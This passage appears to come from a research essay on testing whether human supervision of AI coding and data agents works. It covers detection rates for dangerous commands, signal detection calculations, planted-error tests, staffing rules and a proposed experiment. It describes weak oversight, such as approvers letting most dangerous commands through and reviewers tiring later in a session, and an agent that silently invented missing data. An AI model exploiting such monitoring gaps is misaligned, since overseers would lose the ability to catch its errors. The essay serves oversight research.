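Test 4 places errors among routine cases and compares catch rates early and late in a session. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to this kind of work, for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Besides sensitivity (d′), the theory measures how readily people object, using the criterion:

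c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H and F are the shares of bad and sound actions a person stops, and z is the same conversion as in the formula for d′. A criterion of zero means no leaning either way. A positive one means a leaning toward approval.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Their false-alarm rate is unknown, but the 3% of permission prompts that real users reject can serve as a rough stand-in. Then z(0.136) ≈ −1.10 and z(0.03) ≈ −1.88, so

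d′ = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5.

On these figures, people are poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and they lean strongly toward approving. Telling them to be more suspicious would make them stop more dangerous commands, but also more safe ones. Someone with the same sensitivity but no bias toward approving or rejecting would stop about 65% of dangerous commands and about 35% of safe ones. Few developers would tolerate this for long.

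The calculation is only an illustration, because it mixes two populations. The 13.6% comes from paid testers in a practice environment, and the 3% from developers doing their own work, who may reject a safe command because they prefer another approach, or correctly reject a harmful one. If the testers' false-alarm rate was 1%, d′ would be 1.2, and if it was 10%, d′ would be 0.2.

The missing false-alarm rate also matters for interpreting the drop in refusals from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If false alarms stayed at 3%, sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.2. If they fell to 0.5%, sensitivity did not change and people just became more reluctant to object. Clearer prompts might help in the first case, but in the second a company might do better to cut the number of prompts.

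Even with both rates from the same people, d′ can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, studied airport security officers. When officers followed an instruction to object more readily, their d′ fell, although nothing had happened to their ability. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary more than harmless bags in how suspicious they look, while d′ assumes equal variation. The paper recommends also calculating

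dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

with s = 0.5, which amounts to assuming that bags with prohibited items vary twice as much. For the figures above, dₐ is about −0.2, which would mean that the testers could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all. Nobody knows whether commands behave like luggage in this respect. Researchers could find out by asking supervisors how confident they are in each decision, which gives several pairs of rates instead of one.

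A catch rate doesn't measure how often a reviewer rejects correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. As the explanation attached to each recommendation became more detailed, the models together still caught at least 99% of the errors. But the most affected model, whose own catch rate was excellent, went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

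These subjects were models, so the numbers do not apply to people, but two features of the design do. Each task had a correct and an incorrect version, so false alarms could be compared with catches. Chen and colleagues also checked whether a rejection named the actual error, since a person who refuses a database reset because they dislike the file name has not caught the error.

### Is there enough time and skill?

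For test 5, the clock should stop when the supervisor has prevented or repaired the damage, not when they click on the alert. Experiments on taking over from automated cars often stopped it at the first small turn of the wheel. Hsu and colleagues' "time to competent control" is a stricter and better measure. People who never respond count as having a negative time margin.

A small trial can make supervision look more reliable than it is. If all 60 supervisors in a trial respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 cases without a failure.

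Test 6 needs errors that require real knowledge to find, and the task that Ma and colleagues used is a good model. Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent tended to invent the missing answers from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the resulting model's apparent accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this flaw. Ma and colleagues then had all participants work without AI to improve a flawed plan and evaluate a finished analysis, which measured their judgement separately from the agent's contribution.

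This kind of test may show that nobody qualifies. In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers did best but corrected only eight of 14 defects. None of the groups would have met an 80% target. The sample was also so small that, if the 14 results are treated as independent, the advanced group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 79%.

### Does staffing by level keep people safe?

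Test 8 is the most direct and requires the most resources. Suppose the company with six agents gives each agent the average attention needed at its level: 12 minutes an hour at Level 3, 22 at Level 4 and 2 at Level 5. Agent D then gets 22 of the 40 minutes it needs, B and F get slightly less than they need, and C gets 18 minutes more than it needs. Half the agents have too little supervision, although the total of 72 minutes would be enough for all six if the company divided it correctly.

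The company could instead staff each level for its most demanding agent. This would require 114 minutes and give everyone enough time. Doing the same with the two reversibility groups would take slightly longer, 120 minutes, even though reversibility explained far more of the variance. Tests 2 and 8 can therefore disagree, and a company that mainly wants a safe staffing rule should rely on test 8.

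A real trial would apply the rule to agents that were not used to write it, and compare the result with sharing the same hours equally among those agents. It would need a lot of data because serious errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one action in 1,000 is a missed harmful error, a company would need about 3,000 actions with no such error. It would also have to check all of those actions thoroughly, since the supervisor would not have reported the errors they missed.

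### Is supervisory demand the wrong yardstick?

Many taxonomies have other purposes, and failing these tests is not a good reason to reject them. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, a reply to Skraaning and Jamieson's classification of automation failures, Chiou (2024) defends imperfect taxonomies. Chiou thinks that people could use such a scheme to identify hazards and decide what to test even if they apply it imprecisely, and that we should judge a definition by asking who it is useful to and for what. The eight tests therefore apply only when someone uses a level to decide how people should supervise.

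A more serious version of the objection is that the goal is to prevent harm, and human effort is only one way to do that. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. If automated safeguards prevent most harm, a taxonomy might be more useful as a guide to which backups, filters and restrictions an agent needs. It might also take a lot of attention to catch all the errors of an agent in a sealed test environment, even if those errors would do no damage.

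This is right about technical safeguards, and an organisation could adapt test 8 to them by giving agents at each level the safeguards recommended in its taxonomy and counting the harm. But harm may take a long time to appear. A team may go a year without losing a database even though its supervisors have stopped reading the requests, and tests 4 and 5 would reveal the lapse before the loss. The demand on supervisors also matters as long as an organisation names a person as responsible for catching what the machines miss. If it no longer expects that person to catch anything, it should say so and stop counting them as a safeguard.

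### What if the interface matters more than the level?

The same request can be easy or hard to judge depending on how the agent presents it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, spelling out the consequences of a request raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% without changing who approved what. Gaube and colleagues point out that people may miss a sign of trouble because the interface displays it badly or too briefly.

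The objection may well be correct. Researchers could test how far it holds by giving supervisors at each level two interfaces and comparing how much of the variation in results comes from the level and how much from the interface. If the interface explained more, an organisation would need to record it alongside the level. Hsu and colleagues already do this to some extent. Their T2 requires the system to show the approver the specific resource an action will affect, so a company that displayed only a raw command could not claim that tier.

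No experiment can completely separate the effect of the autonomy level from the effect of the interface. An observer has no approval prompts to reword, and an approver's interface necessarily differs from a log. The fairest comparison is probably between levels that each have the best interface available.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Supervisors may catch planted errors because the errors look odd, or ignore them because they seem implausible. Airports have faced this problem for decades. Many use software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of real bags, and regulators in many countries require it. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

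Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images. About 34% had a visible artefact, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common for loose items in trays (65%) than for bags (8%). The paper concludes that the method still serves its purpose, but warns that officers might learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons.

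Planting errors also makes errors more common. People who rarely see a target flag fewer items, whether good or bad. Airports project images of threats into X-ray scans partly to counteract this and to give officers feedback. An organisation that plants an error every day may therefore catch a larger share of errors than it would if it stopped. This is a good reason to continue, but the measured rate may not apply to teams without planted errors.

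Researchers could make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that agents have actually made. They could also mix these with untouched work and ask experienced developers to pick out the planted cases. If the developers do no better than chance, the errors are realistic enough. Researchers would still need to check that people who catch more planted errors also catch more natural ones. Hsu and colleagues add that testing people in this way requires labour protections, so that employers do not use the results to punish them.

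### A feasible study

The following design would cover tests 1 to 7 for three of Feng and colleagues' roles. Researchers would build 48 simulated agent set-ups, one for every combination of these features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| User's role | Consultant, approver, observer |
| Consequences | Reversible, irreversible |
| Checking | Easy, hard |
| Agent's capability | Weaker model, stronger model |
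| Task | Changing an online shop, analysing company data |

The participants would be 156 working developers, 52 in each role. Half of the developers in each role would see raw commands and log lines, and the other half would see plain descriptions of their consequences. Each developer would supervise four set-ups, and in each one at least 50 routine actions would come before a planted error. Each set-up would also include a correct action that resembles the error, such as resetting a test database instead of the live one, so that researchers could measure false alarms.

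Each person would have a short time limit for two set-ups and a long one for the other two, assigned at random. The difference in catch rates between the two limits would help researchers estimate how many minutes each kind of set-up needs. Nobody would learn their results until the end, because noticing one error can make people more alert to the next.

The number of people follows from the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose that is a catch rate of 40% in one role and 60% in another. With an 80% chance of detecting it, and allowing for three comparisons between roles, researchers need about 126 independent judgements per role. Four judgements by the same person are not independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the requirement grows by a factor of

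1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6,

to about 201 judgements, or 51 people with four each. Rounding up to 52 makes the groups even. The correlation is a guess, and a small pilot should check it.

The number of set-ups matters as much, because tests 2, 3 and 7 compare agents rather than people. With 48 set-ups, a random grouping into three levels would explain about 4% of the variance on average, compared with 40% for six agents. If reversibility, ease of checking and capability explained half of the variance, and the role added ten percentage points, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the role's contribution.

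For test 6, a skills test would sort the developers into three equal bands before they were assigned to roles. Its scores would be more reliable than the self-ratings in earlier experiments, and bands of this size would give each band's catch rate to within about nine percentage points. For test 1, two people who had not built the set-ups would assign each set-up a level from its documentation. They should also rate some commercial agents, whose manuals are likely to be less clear than a researcher's description.

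The sessions would be long but manageable. Two hundred decisions would take just under an hour at the 16 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues recorded for short prompts, and almost two hours at the 33 seconds they recorded for prompts that spelled out consequences. Approvers and observers would make fewer decisions but have more to read.

This study could be used to test the taxonomy but not to evaluate any single agent. Each set-up would have only 13 planted errors, so if supervisors caught about half of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. A two-hour session also wouldn't show what happens after months with a reliable agent. That would require a field trial, which test 8 needs anyway.

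Few companies could afford all this for their own agents. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same dilemma under the EU's AI Act. A checklist can cheaply confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have been trained, but not that oversight works. Experiments can show whether it works, but they are expensive and their results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest using a checklist and adding experiments where it leaves doubt. The online shop could run such an experiment by planting one realistic request to reset the live database among a few weeks of ordinary prompts, blocking it from running, and recording who refuses it and how long they take.
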